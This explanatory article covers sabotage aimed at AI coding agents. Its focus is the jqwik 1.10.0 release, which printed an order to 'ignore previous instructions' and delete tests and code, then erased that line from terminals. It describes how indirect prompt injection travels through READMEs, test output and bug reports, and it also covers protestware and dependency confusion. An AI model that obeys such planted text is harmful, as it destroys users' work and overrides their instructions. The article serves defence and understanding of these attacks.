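# Sabotage aimed at AI coding agents and the software supply-chain record

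## How do other people's code and text reach a coding agent?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, is an AI model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, with little or no human approval of each step. Like human programmers, coding agents download software that strangers wrote, run it and read its output. Anyone who can change that software can therefore reach the agent and, through it, the user's files and accounts. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java library, made it print an instruction telling coding agents to delete work.

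Sabotage aimed at AI coding agents applies an old method, the software supply-chain attack, to a new target. In such an attack, somebody puts harmful code into a component that other projects use and waits for those projects to pick it up. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 107 ways of doing this to open-source software and links them to 94 real incidents.

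### Packages, updates, install scripts and CI

A package is a bundle of reusable code that other projects download. Public services called registries store and serve packages: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, and Maven Central for Java. A developer lists the packages a project needs, called its dependencies, and a program called a package manager fetches them, along with their own dependencies, and so on. The person with the right to change and release a package is its maintainer, and users may not know who that is. Ladisa and colleagues describe how even anonymous accounts can become maintainers after a run of good contributions.

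Installing a few packages can bring in many more. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted the packages behind 50 popular projects in each of ten programming ecosystems. The average Maven project named 5.4 packages and drew in another 74.9 through them. For npm the figures were 30.9 and 52.8, and for PyPI 4.2 and 6.1. In one Java example, eight named packages became 127. Maven's 74.9 has a standard deviation of 133.7, so some very large dependency trees raise the average. The npm and Maven figures are also not quite comparable, since the npm count includes development tools and the Maven count appears to leave out packages that only the tests use. Hardly anyone reads that much code. As Trail of Bits puts it in *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions* (2025), installing third-party code comes down to trusting its maintainers.

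Projects have to renew that trust with every release. npm projects usually specify a range of acceptable versions, and a lock file fixes the exact ones until somebody updates them. GitHub's Dependabot is one of the services that automate updates. When a new release appears, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for the project to accept. Attackers hope that many projects will adopt a bad release before anyone notices, so since July 2026 Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a routine update, according to GitHub. It still proposes security fixes immediately. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) calls a dependency "particularly devious" if it was trustworthy for several versions and turns malicious in a minor upgrade.

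A stranger's code often first runs during installation. Packages can include install scripts, which run automatically at that point, for example to compile something for the user's machine, and GitHub acknowledges that several popular packages rely on them. Until version 12 in July 2026, npm ran these scripts for every package in the dependency tree. It now skips a dependency's install scripts by default unless the user has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Python has not made the same change. The documentation for its package manager, pip's *Secure installs*, warns that a default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", though users can prevent this by refusing packages that arrive as source code. Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues (2023) compared seven ecosystems in *The Hitchhiker's Guide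 to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* and found no way for a Java or Go package to run code at installation.

These differences are easy to exaggerate, because people install packages in order to use them. A Java library that runs no code when it is installed will still run when the project builds, tests or starts. Blocking install scripts removes the attacker's earliest and most reliable opportunity but leaves the later ones.

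Much of this happens again on a server. Continuous integration, or CI, is the practice of building and testing a project automatically after each change, as GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains. CI servers often hold credentials that attackers look for, including those used to publish new releases.

### Fixing a failing build, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code divides an agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model only proposes each action. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model uses to work out its next step.

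Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, draw the line of trust through that context. They trust the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured, and the user's private settings. They distrust everything that comes from the repository or from a command's output. Suppose, then, that a build is failing because a package is missing or out of date:

1. The agent reads the repository. No stranger's code has run yet, but strangers' text is already coming in: the README, the comments in the source files, and AGENTS.md, a file that tells coding agents how to behave in that repository and that the harness loads automatically. Any contributor may have written these. If the job began with a bug report, anybody with a GitHub account may have written that, and it can contain text that GitHub's web page does not display but the agent receives in full.

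2. The agent installs packages. Install scripts run wherever the package manager permits them. The text that the install command displays comes back to the agent, though package managers may hide what the scripts themselves print. The agent may also have picked the package. Vyskočil and colleagues count this ability to install things without asking among the benefits of coding agents, and then list it as a risk too.

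3. The agent runs the tests. Now every package that the tests load gets to run, along with the project's own code. Permission to run tests is thus a much larger grant than it sounds. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, a Python test runner, which imports the project's modules as part of its normal work.

4. The agent reads the output. Anything that any of those packages printed enters the context in the same block as the test results. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, a doctored test file prints an official-looking notice asking for a change to a security key, and the agent has no means of distinguishing it from a real message.

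5. The agent edits files and runs the tests again, so the same code runs a second time and the same text comes back. If it then commits its work, the CI server runs everything once more, with the server's credentials in place of the developer's.

Text from the first step is normally still in the context at the fifth. But when a session grows long, the harness condenses the context into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions the user gave early in the conversation may be lost.

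The possible harm depends on what the agent can do, and by default it can do a lot. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type, and Vyskočil and colleagues note that an agent on a personal laptop also has its owner's access to passwords and login credentials. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start in a mode where a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Users who want to approve file edits and commands themselves have to select that option. Vyskočil and colleagues expect that most developers would sooner or later click "allow all" anyway. They offer no measurement of this, but the change in defaults is consistent with it.

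### Planted code and planted text

Below, a trap is code or text that somebody has planted to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Whether the trap is code or text makes a large difference.

Planted code, such as a package that deletes files when loaded, does its damage whether a human developer, a CI server or an agent runs it. The model's judgement matters only beforehand, when the agent decides whether to install or run the code. *LivePI (2026)*, a benchmark that tests agents against similar attacks, includes a malicious package and labels it "code-centric rather than prompt-centric". A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not catch this attack, because it contains no instruction to the model.

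Planted text needs more steps than planted code to do harm. It must reach the model's context, the model must take it as an instruction, and the agent must be able to carry it out. A human developer who finds an order to delete files in a build log will not follow it. Whether an agent follows it depends on which model reads it and what the user has allowed, so the same printed line can do nothing on one machine and destroy a day's work on another. A running program printed the jqwik message, but it still counts as planted text because printing a sentence is harmless in itself.

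Prompt injection means writing text so that a model will take it as an instruction, and placing it where the model will read it. The kind that concerns coding agents is what researchers call indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through material the model handles while working rather than from the user.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database executes them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. He explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database treats commands and data as different things. Programmers could therefore prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries, which enforce that difference so that the database never interprets a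 visitor's input as a command. A language model has no comparable distinction to enforce. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. In David C's phrase, "there is only ever 'next token'". The user's request is in the same sequence as the README and the test output.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by training models to give the user's instructions priority, marking outside material as data, and running detectors over it. These measures make prompt injection less likely to succeed but don't rule it out, and David C concludes that it may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. That conclusion leaves open how often attacks succeed. A model that ignored 999 out of 1,000 planted instructions would still have no reliable boundary between instructions and data, but its users would be far safer than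 those of a model that ignored half.

If nobody can promise that the model will ignore planted text, the remaining option is to limit what it can do after reading some. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is quite workable for an assistant that reads email, but awkward for a coding agent, whose job is to read the output of strangers' code and then change the user's files in response. Applied strictly to a single agent, the rule would stop the build repair after step one, once the agent had read a README or source comment that a stranger wrote.

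### The maintainer, the intruder and the squatter

Three sorts of people are in a position to plant a trap, and they differ in what they have to do first.

A package's own maintainer needs no preliminary step to reach its users, because the maintainer already has the right to publish and the users already have the package. Most software supply-chain defences do not apply, because they check whether a release is what its maintainer intended, which a malicious maintainer's release is. Provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package, would still be accurate. *Threats & mitigations*, written for a since-replaced version of the supply-chain security framework SLSA, lists a producer who sets out to harm users as the first threat and states that the framework's controls cannot directly mitigate it. Users have to judge whether the producer deserves trust, for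 instance by considering whether it has a reputation to lose. The catalogue of 107 attack methods by Ladisa and colleagues excludes malicious maintainers from its scope.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) classifies the places where text can be hidden on GitHub according to who writes there and whose agents read it. Anyone can write a bug report, and the project's own agents read it, so the project is the likely victim. Maintainers write the README, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's users. The same applies to text that a package prints.

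An intruder can take over a package or tool that belongs to somebody else. According to GitHub, such attacks often begin with phishing messages to maintainers, or with a flaw in a project's CI set-up that lets a stranger's proposed change run as code. The attackers then steal whatever credentials they find and use them to publish malicious versions of other packages. Here the maintainer is a victim too, and provenance and two-step login can help. An intruder can also become a maintainer, by doing honest work on a project for long enough to be given maintainer access.

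A squatter needs no access to anyone's project. SLSA (2024) notes that many package managers identify a package by its name alone, so registering a name that someone will request by mistake can be enough. The name might be a misspelling of a popular package, the name of a company's private package (dependency confusion), or a name that a model made up and then tried to install. When an agent chooses and installs packages by itself, a person also loses the chance to question the name first.

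## What happened with jqwik 1.10.0?

Johannes Link, a German developer who maintains jqwik, planted the trap himself. The security company Snyk reported in *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) that he had made the change on purpose, with no sign of an exploit or stolen credentials. He objects to generative AI on ethical grounds and did not want coding agents to use his library at all.

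### Why agents read what a testing library prints

jqwik is a Java library for property-based testing. In an ordinary test, a programmer picks an input and writes down the expected answer. In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule, for example that a bigger discount never raises the total price, and the library tries to break it with generated inputs. According to jqwik's user guide, it makes 1,000 attempts per rule by default. When an input breaks the rule, jqwik looks for a simpler one that also breaks it and reports both, along with the error.

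An agent might finish a job without opening a library's README, but it can hardly fix a failing test without reading the test output, which includes whatever else jqwik prints. In the sample that a user published, the added sentence appeared between Maven's count of passed and failed tests and the heading for the final results.

The guide tells Maven users to declare jqwik as a test-only dependency, which keeps it out of the finished product. Version 1.10.0 was therefore a problem for developers' computers and CI servers, but hardly one for people who use software tested with jqwik.

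### The release of 25 May

Link added the seven-line trap to jqwik's public source code on 23 May 2026. *Open source project contains hidden instruction for "AI" agents* (OSNews, 2026) describes him as the project's sole developer, so probably nobody else reviewed the change. Two days later he published version 1.10.0 on Maven Central. Whenever it ran a project's tests, this version printed an order to ignore earlier instructions and delete jqwik tests and code.

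A person using a terminal would not normally have noticed the sentence. Terminals act on control codes, which are special characters that programs use to move the cursor, change a colour or erase a line. Straight after printing the sentence, jqwik sent codes to erase the line, so on an interactive terminal the sentence vanished as soon as it appeared. CI logs, the test panels in programming editors and many coding agents' harnesses record the raw characters without acting on the codes, so they kept the whole sentence.

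That difference would have made an accident hard to explain. If an agent had deleted some tests, and its user had restored them and run the build by hand to see what had gone wrong, the user would have seen a normal test report. In documentation he wrote after the discovery, Link said the erasing was meant to avoid disturbing human readers.

Press reports were vague about what an agent that followed the instruction would have destroyed. *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* (Ars Technica, 2026) referred to work "produced by the testing app", but jqwik's users write the tests themselves, often after careful thought about what a program should do. The word "code" in the instruction was even vaguer, since a model could have taken it to mean only the code that calls jqwik, or the whole project.

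Automatic checks had little to catch. Package scanners look for signs such as install scripts, network connections, file changes and disguised code. Compared with version 1.9, version 1.10.0 added none of these, but it printed one more sentence. Its provenance was also in order, because the real maintainer had released it through his usual build process.

The setup in jqwik's guide specifies an exact version number, so projects that follow it got 1.10.0 only when a person or an update service raised that number. Snyk writes that plenty of projects depend on jqwik but gives no count, and nobody has published how many ran 1.10.0 while an agent was reading the output.

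### Discovery and dispute on 27 May

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, received the new version in a project through Dependabot. On 27 May, two days after the release, Batllet reported the sentence on GitHub.

Accounts differ on whether Batllet or the coding agent noticed the line first. In Snyk's timeline, Batllet spotted it in the CI logs and thought it odd. In the report Batllet sent to Anthropic's Claude Code project, the agent noticed it during its first test run and raised it before doing anything else. In both accounts, the next step was to take apart the published package. The line came from a method named for printing a message to coding agents, and the package matched jqwik's public source code. Batllet had at first feared that an intruder had tampered with the library, but these findings ruled that out.

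Batllet opened two GitHub issues that morning, about twenty minutes apart: number 708 with jqwik and number 62741 with Claude Code. The jqwik issue was conciliatory. It did not ask Link to remove the message, and it proposed three alternatives:

- explain the message in the release notes or the README;
- add a setting that switches it off;
- replace the order to delete things with a harmless one, which would test an agent's robustness just as well.

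Batllet had assumed that Link was testing whether agents obey stray instructions. Link's own description was "openly communicated resistance".

OSNews, which sides with Link and calls Batllet a "slopcoder", reports that Batllet posted four very long comments, all written by AI. It says Link was willing to discuss the matter but first wanted to know whether he was dealing with a human. Other users then joined in, including one who called the trap "childish" and another who questioned whether it was legal everywhere, according to Ars Technica. Batllet's main objection was that the trap would harm the human user whose work the agent deleted, since the agent has no interests of its own. Link found it funny that supporters of generative AI would complain about destroying other people's work. The issue was open for a little over five hours.

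Batllet found the sentence two days after the release. That is quick for a supply-chain incident, but it depended on luck, because a project had taken the update promptly and somebody, or some agent, was reading the output. Dependabot's three-day waiting period, which GitHub introduced in July, would have kept 1.10.0 out of Batllet's project until 28 May at the earliest. It is less clear that the delay would have protected anyone, because a waiting period helps only if somebody else installs the release and looks at it closely in the meantime.

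### The revised notes and version 1.10.1

Link responded to the issue by documenting the behaviour. He wrote that jqwik was not meant for AI coding agents at all, quoted the sentence in full and explained how jqwik removed it from terminals. Ars Technica and Snyk describe this as a change to the release notes for 1.10.0. The user guide now has a very similar passage under the heading "Anti-AI Usage Clause". When Ars Technica contacted Link, he said he was getting threats from many sides and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

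Version 1.10.1 came out soon afterwards, before Snyk published its analysis on 2 June. Its new message tells AI agents they must not use the library, then orders them to disregard previous instructions and ignore all results from jqwik's tests. The message now stays visible in the terminal unless the user turns on a setting that erases it.

As Snyk notes, jqwik 1.10.1 still contains a prompt injection, though a softer one. Some later coverage overstated the change, such as the blog Herm-an's Workshop (2026), which wrote that Link had rolled the trap back and that it was gone. An agent that obeyed the new injection to the letter would delete no files, but it might keep editing without regard to the tests and give its user code that fails them. That is a much smaller harm than deletion, and a user can discover it by running the tests. The visible message also gives people a fair chance of finding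 out why an agent has stopped co-operating.

jqwik's website went on to tell users that they "should no longer use" version 1.10.0, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* (2026). A project that had installed it would go on printing the original order until somebody changed the version. Snyk advises developers to search their dependency lists for version 1.10.0 of jqwik-engine, the component that held the trap. That search can miss affected projects. The standard set-up in jqwik's guide names a package called simply jqwik, which brings in the engine as one of its own dependencies, so a project's list may never mention the engine.

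Link gave his account on 9 June in a blog post called *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair*. He maintained that he had never hidden the change and that there was no evidence it had worked. He also described the personal and professional consequences he had faced.

### Did Link disclose the trap at release?

Snyk states that the release notes of 25 May did not mention the hidden behaviour, and Ars Technica calls the changes undocumented. Batllet found no mention of the message in the release notes, the README or the user guide. However, the notes for 1.10.0 at some point included an entry under breaking changes that strongly discouraged using jqwik 1.10 and later with coding agents. This entry may not have been there on the first day, because the descriptions of it date from after the discovery, when Link was already revising the documentation.

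Even if the entry was there from the start, Snyk and Batllet can still be right. A warning that agents should not use a library is different from a notice that the library will tell them to delete things. The answer depends on where a user looked:

| Where a user might have looked on 25 May | What was there |
|---|---|
| Public source code | The whole change, in a method named for its purpose |
| Release notes | No mention of the printed order; perhaps a warning against using coding agents |
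| README and user guide | No mention that Batllet could find |
| An interactive terminal | A sentence that vanished at once |
| A CI log or an agent's context | The full sentence |

Link's claim holds for the source code. He made the change publicly, under his own name, and didn't disguise it there. Anyone who compared the two versions would have understood it within a minute. But few people read a testing library's source before accepting a routine update, and TechSpot notes that this one looked routine at first glance. For everyone else, the places where a maintainer normally announces changes didn't mention this one, and the terminal erased the remaining evidence. Without reading the code or a log, a user on 25 May could have learned at most that Link disliked coding agents, not what his library would instruct them to do.

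### Did any agent delete anything?

Nobody has produced a confirmed case of the trap working. The only documented encounter between a named agent and the original message is Batllet's. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, flagged the instruction, did not follow it, and searched the downloaded packages until it found where the sentence came from. It also saved a note so that later sessions on the same project would recognise the message. Snyk's answer to whether the trap worked is "mostly no", and Link says there is no evidence that it did.

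Batllet's session is weak evidence about agents in general because it involved one strong model on one occasion, and the report comes from the user. A weaker model might have done worse, as might the same model partway through a long session with much else in its context. Snyk raises the possibility that a less careful agent could obey, but as a concern about the future.

The contrary claim goes back to the title of another issue on jqwik's GitHub page, which alleged the loss of months of work. Herm-an's Workshop repeated the title in mid-June and claimed that the bots had complied. A day later, ThreatCluster's *Jqwik Developer Embeds Bot-Targeted Code Deletion in Testing Framework* (2026) stated that the command "led to the deletion of tests and logs". Neither identifies a person who lost files, an affected project or an agent that complied. ThreatCluster's text is an AI-written news summary,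 and its mention of logs makes it less credible, because the message contained no instruction to delete logs. Both accounts appear to repeat the allegation, and they do not confirm it.

The allegation is also a little odd. Most software projects keep their history in a version-control system such as Git, from which a developer can restore a deleted file in seconds. A developer could lose months of work only if they had not saved it there or if the agent had also destroyed the history. Both can happen, but a loss on that scale should leave traces, such as a record of the agent's session or a gap in the project's history, and nobody has published any.

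Smaller losses could have gone unnoticed. A user who found a few tests missing might have blamed a mistake by the agent and restored them without connecting the loss to jqwik. Snyk therefore advised anyone who had run an agent with 1.10.0 to check their version history for deletions they could not explain. But the affair drew wide attention within days, and people who had lost work had good reason to report it. Months later, no victim has been documented, which makes widespread damage unlikely but doesn't show that every agent refused.

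### Who left

Few users are known to have left jqwik. Batllet removed it from the project where the message had turned up. A co-maintainer of pgjdbc, the software that connects Java programs to PostgreSQL databases, said he would look elsewhere for property-based testing. Neither had reported any damage.

Other developers kept recommending the library, in at least one case for work that involves agents. *jqwik Property-Based Testing* (Eisele, 2026), a tutorial from September, suggests using jqwik to check code that coding agents have written. An agent that writes its own tests may copy its mistakes into them, but a rule that a person has stated independently can expose those mistakes. In the tutorial's example, a price calculator that rounds too early passes 50 ordinary tests, and a jqwik rule catches the error. An agent that ran such a check with version 1.10.1 would receive the failure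 report together with an order to ignore it.

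## What did maintainers who sabotaged their own packages do before 2026?

Other maintainers had turned packages against some of their users before Link did. Protestware is software whose own maintainer has changed it to make a political or moral point. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) separates benign cases, which aim only to raise awareness, from malignant ones, which harm users. The best-known incidents date from 2016 to 2022, and most involve npm. Because these incidents made the news, they are a better guide to what this kind of sabotage can do than to how often it happens.

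### Withdrawn packages: left-pad and chef-sugar

In 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu had an npm package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. They could not agree, so npm, Inc., which ran the registry, gave the name to the company. On 22 March Koçulu withdrew kik and 272 other packages without warning. One of them was left-pad, a small helper that most of its users had only because another package depended on it. Hundreds of builds began failing every minute, and npm later wrote that the withdrawal had affected many thousands of projects.

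Another developer published an identical left-pad within ten minutes, but he had to give it a new version number. Babel and Atom, two popular programming tools, relied on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3, so the errors continued until npm restored that version from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours. Builds failed at Kik and for developers who had no part in the dispute. Requiring an exact version of a dependency is the usual protection against a bad update, but it does not help when that version is removed.

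Seth Vargo's 2019 protest was aimed more narrowly, at his former employer, Chef, whose software configures servers. He objected to Chef's contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. On 19 September he withdrew several packages, including chef-sugar, from RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. According to Chef (2019), he first removed the packages' other owners. Customers' configuration runs started failing, and Chef found the cause about 75 minutes after the first report. RubyGems restored the packages the next day, after Chef showed that it owned them. Chef's chief executive told staff that the withdrawal had affected production systems at a number of customers, but the company published no count. Chef wrote in its incident log that customers' data was unaffected.

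Vargo replaced the code with a notice, *Chef Sugar* (2019), in which he apologised for the disruption and offered to restore everything if Chef cancelled the contract. Four days after the withdrawal, Chef announced that it would let the contract expire the following year, as reported in Business Insider India's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract* (2019). No other protester described here came as close to getting what they asked for. Critics had already been attacking the contract publicly, so Vargo's protest wasn't the only pressure on Chef. But he inconvenienced Chef's paying customers, who were well placed to complain to the company.

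### Broken packages: colors and faker

In November 2020 Marak Squires, tired of working for big companies for free, wrote that they should either pay him a six-figure salary or maintain their own copies of his projects. On 5 January 2022 he emptied faker, a package that generates made-up data for tests. Three days later he released a version of colors, a package that adds colour to terminal text, that looped endlessly and filled the screen with gibberish.

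colors had over 20 million downloads a week. Snyk's *Open source maintainer pulls the plug on npm packages colors and faker* (2022), published the day after the release, put downloads of the broken version at 95,397. Users noticed quickly because their programs hung. Many suspected an intruder at first, according to Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer*, since attackers had recently hijacked several other npm packages.

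In *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022), a post on his blog research!rsc, the programmer Russ Cox explained why the damage spread so fast. When somebody installed a command-line tool, npm chose the newest version of each dependency that the tool's author had allowed. The author might have tested the tool with an older version and recorded it in a lock file, but npm ignored that file when other people installed the tool. The new version of colors therefore reached users before the tools' authors could try it. Cox cited counts of 18,971 packages that depended on colors directly and at least 42,000 more that depended on it indirectly. He pointed out that this release had only printed garbage and that the next one would be worse.

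Squires's sabotage of colors disrupted projects at companies he was angry with, including Amazon's Cloud Development Kit and Facebook's testing tool Jest. It also disrupted many smaller open-source projects, and Snyk warned that cutting off access to packages hurts other maintainers too. The total harm is unknown. CNCF's *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer* describes those affected only as "a large but unknown number of users".

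### Overwritten files: node-ipc

Cox's warning came true two months later. Brandon Nozaki Miller maintained node-ipc, a package that lets programs exchange data and was downloaded about 1.06 million times a week. On 7 March 2022, in protest at Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he published a version that looked up the apparent location of a machine's internet address. If the location was in Russia or Belarus, the package overwrote every file it could with a heart symbol. The README didn't mention the new behaviour, and Miller had encoded the names of the two countries so that a casual reader of the code would not have recognised them.

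Snyk's *Alert* (2022) dates a second destructive release to about ten hours after the first, and a clean release to about five hours after that, so the destructive code was available for roughly fifteen hours. Trend Micro's *How Shady Code Commits Compromise the Security of the Open-Source Ecosystem* gives a figure of five hours, which matches only the time the second release was available. Snyk suspects that Miller backed down because of a complaint on GitHub.

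A milder change a week later reached far more people. Miller had also written peacenotwar, a package that leaves an anti-war text file on the user's desktop. On 15 March he added it to node-ipc's stable 9.x series, which the command-line tool for the Vue.js web framework used. The game engine Unity also shipped with the new version, and its users were surprised to find the file. Unity released a fix the next day.

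Some coverage conflated the two changes. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the Vue tool had gained a component designed to wipe files in Russia and Belarus, and Trend Micro wrote that websites using Vue might already have lost content. Snyk's version history suggests that the Vue tool did not pull in the destructive code, because it accepted only 9.x releases of node-ipc and the code was in 10.1.1 and 10.1.2.

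It is still unclear who lost files. Snyk writes that the destructive releases definitely hit some users, citing reports in public repositories. Miller denied having wiped anyone's drive, according to ITPro's *Open source dev attacked for spreading data-wiping 'protestware'*. The most serious allegation came from a GitHub user who claimed to work for an American NGO and said the update had deleted evidence of Russian war crimes from a server in Belarus. The post later disappeared, and Fortune (2022) reported that no NGO had come forward to support it. The story may well be false, but nothing in Miller's code would have prevented it, because an internet address doesn't reveal what the machine's owner thinks about the war.

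Miller defended himself much as Link did four years later. Kula and Treude record that he called everything "public, documented, licensed and open source". That was true of the later releases, whose README mentioned peacenotwar, but for the destructive releases only the source code was public.

### Anti-war messages: es5-ext, event-source-polyfill and styled-components

In the same month, the maintainers of three other npm packages protested the invasion only with messages. Checkmarx's *New Protestware Found Lurking in Highly Popular NPM Package* covers es5-ext and styled-components, and BleepingComputer (2022) covers event-source-polyfill.

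| Package and date of change | What it did | Weekly downloads | Problems for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| es5-ext, 7 March | Printed a call for peace during installation on machines set to Russian time zones | Nearly 13 million | Some reported that early versions broke installation |
| event-source-polyfill, 17 March | Showed an anti-war message to Russian users of applications built with it | Over 600,000 | Some feared it could break applications in rare cases |
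| styled-components, 24 March | Printed a message during installation on machines set to Russian | About 4 million | The first version failed to install |

The worst disruption came when the maintainer of styled-components accidentally left out the file that contained the message, which made installation fail for many developers and build systems, whatever language they used. A corrected version followed quickly. Trend Micro adds that time-zone checks are imprecise, so anyone who used es5-ext could have received its message by accident.

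Messages took longer to attract complaints when nothing broke. The first GitHub issue about the es5-ext message appeared on 15 March, about a week after the change. The event-source-polyfill message, which appeared in people's browsers, drew its first after one day. The messages also lasted. ReversingLabs later found the es5-ext code inside other software, including the Windows installer for the Signal messaging app. The maintainers of styled-components eventually removed their message, saying in the release notes that it was out of date and that "the message has been received".

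SweetAlert2, a package for pop-up windows with over 700,000 weekly downloads, targets returning visitors to Russian and Belarusian websites whose browsers are set to Russian. It stops their mouse from working and plays the Ukrainian national anthem. Its maintainer has disclosed this on the package's npm page for years. In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Socket reported the same code in at least 28 other packages, none of which mentioned it (Brown, 2025). Developers had probably copied it from SweetAlert2 without noticing. A warning on one package's page does not reach the users of other packages that copy its code.

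### How developers reacted

Reactions depended on what the package had done. BleepingComputer reported that developers were divided over colors, with some praising Squires for standing up to big corporations, while node-ipc drew sharp criticism. One commenter said some people would consider the event-source-polyfill message malware, but people in Russia might find it useful.

In the main study of these reactions, *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (2024), Fan, Wang and colleagues collected discussions of colors and es5-ext from GitHub, Reddit and Hacker News and classified 684 posts by hand. The writers opposed the protest in 21% of the posts, supported it in 11%, and took no clear position in the other 68%. Opponents were often blunt or abusive. One argued that the code was not the maintainer's to wreck because the project had 44 contributors. A supporter replied,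 in effect, that anyone who had suffered serious disruption was at fault for installing the latest version without checking it.

These percentages mostly describe reactions to colors, which accounts for 578 of the 684 posts. In *Going Viral* (2024), an earlier poster from the same project, Fan and colleagues reported that 77% of posts about es5-ext expressed opinions, compared with 50% for colors. Many more of the colors posts were technical, which makes sense because users of colors had something to repair.

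Fan and colleagues also checked whether people stopped using colors. Of 146 code repositories that depended on it, 77% made no change to the dependency and 15% removed it. They compared this with ua-parser, a package that an intruder had hijacked. There, 82% of dependent repositories upgraded to a newer version and 6% removed the package. The removal rate was higher for colors, and 6% of the 18 repositories that used ua-parser is a single repository, so the figures don't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that developers are less likely to abandon protestware than vulnerable software. Far fewer users of colors upgraded, and they suggest a good reason for this, that a protesting maintainer is unlikely to publish a repaired version. Some of the repositories that made no change may also have been inactive.

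The study can't tell us whether people abandon packages that only print messages. The one repository it examined for es5-ext was es5-ext itself.

After Miller sabotaged node-ipc, Snyk recommended avoiding the package and asked whether anyone would trust him again. He maintained more than 40 other packages, though Snyk found no sabotage in them. At least one other developer started a separate version of node-ipc. A GitHub user quoted by Kula and Treude thought the trust that open source depended on was "practically gone". Yet four years later node-ipc still averaged 822,000 downloads a week, according to SafeDep's *Compromised node-ipc on npm* (2026), only about a fifth fewer than before. Many of those downloads come from automated builds and from other packages that need node-ipc, so they are a poor measure of trust. But they suggest that developers can lose faith in a maintainer and still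 keep the package, as most jqwik users appear to have done.

### How far this applies to coding agents

jqwik 1.10.0 resembled es5-ext in what its code did, which was to print a sentence. What the sentence asked for was closer to node-ipc. The earlier cases are therefore a useful guide to some aspects of the jqwik trap and a poor guide to others.

They are most useful on updates. Automatic updates carried colors to many users within a day, and Batllet received jqwik 1.10.0 through Dependabot. A coding agent that updates dependencies while fixing a build is another route for new versions to arrive automatically.

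In the earlier cases, much of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the grievance. This is only partly true of jqwik. Link objected to people using coding agents, and only projects where somebody used one were at risk. That made his target narrower than Miller's, since Miller's code could hit any machine that seemed to be in Russia or Belarus. But programmers usually share their projects, so somebody who had never used an agent could have lost tests because a colleague ran one.

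Damage is much harder to estimate for planted text than for broken code. A program that loaded the broken colors would hang, so the number of downloads gives a rough idea of the disruption. The download count for jqwik 1.10.0 would include every developer who ran the tests without an agent and every agent that ignored the instruction.

Sabotage aimed at agents could also take longer to discover. The anti-war messages were meant for human readers, but jqwik erased its instruction to agents from interactive terminals, and nothing broke if an agent ignored it. An agent that ignored such an instruction without telling its user would protect that user's files, but other users would get no warning.

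A registry can repair some kinds of sabotage but not others. npm could restore left-pad within hours because it had a copy, but it had no copy of the files that node-ipc overwrote. Similarly, if a coding agent obeyed an instruction to delete tests, Maven Central would have no copy of them.

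## How do planted packages get installed under trusted or invented names?

jqwik and node-ipc reached people who had already chosen to use them. A squatter has to register a name that somebody's computer will ask for, such as the name of a company's private package, one that a language model made up, or one that a website's documentation got wrong.

### Dependency confusion

Suppose a company has written a package called my-internal-package, the example name in Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, and keeps version 1.4 of it on a private server. The company's developers also need public packages, so their package manager checks both the private server and the public registry. If a stranger publishes a different package on the public registry under the same name and calls it version 50, the package manager treats it as the newer release and installs the stranger's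 code. This can happen without anyone misspelling the package name or breaking into the private server.

Whether a planted package is installed in place of a company's own depends on the package manager and its settings. Willison (2021) described a pip option that adds a second registry to search. With this option, pip checks both registries and installs the copy with the higher version number, although a developer might expect the company's own server to take priority.

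In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that many large companies could be infiltrated through the names of their internal packages. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) describes how he found these names in source code the companies had published. None of the names existed on the public registries, so he published packages under them. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that he reached 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Netflix, Tesla and Uber. The companies paid him $130,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Neither account gives the number of companies he tried, so his success rate can't be calculated from them.

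Birsan's packages ran only a short script on the machines they reached. The script contacted him, which proved that his code had run inside a company's network and could connect to the outside. He installed no malware, and he worked under either the companies' bug-bounty rules or agreements made in advance. A criminal could have used the same access to run any program.

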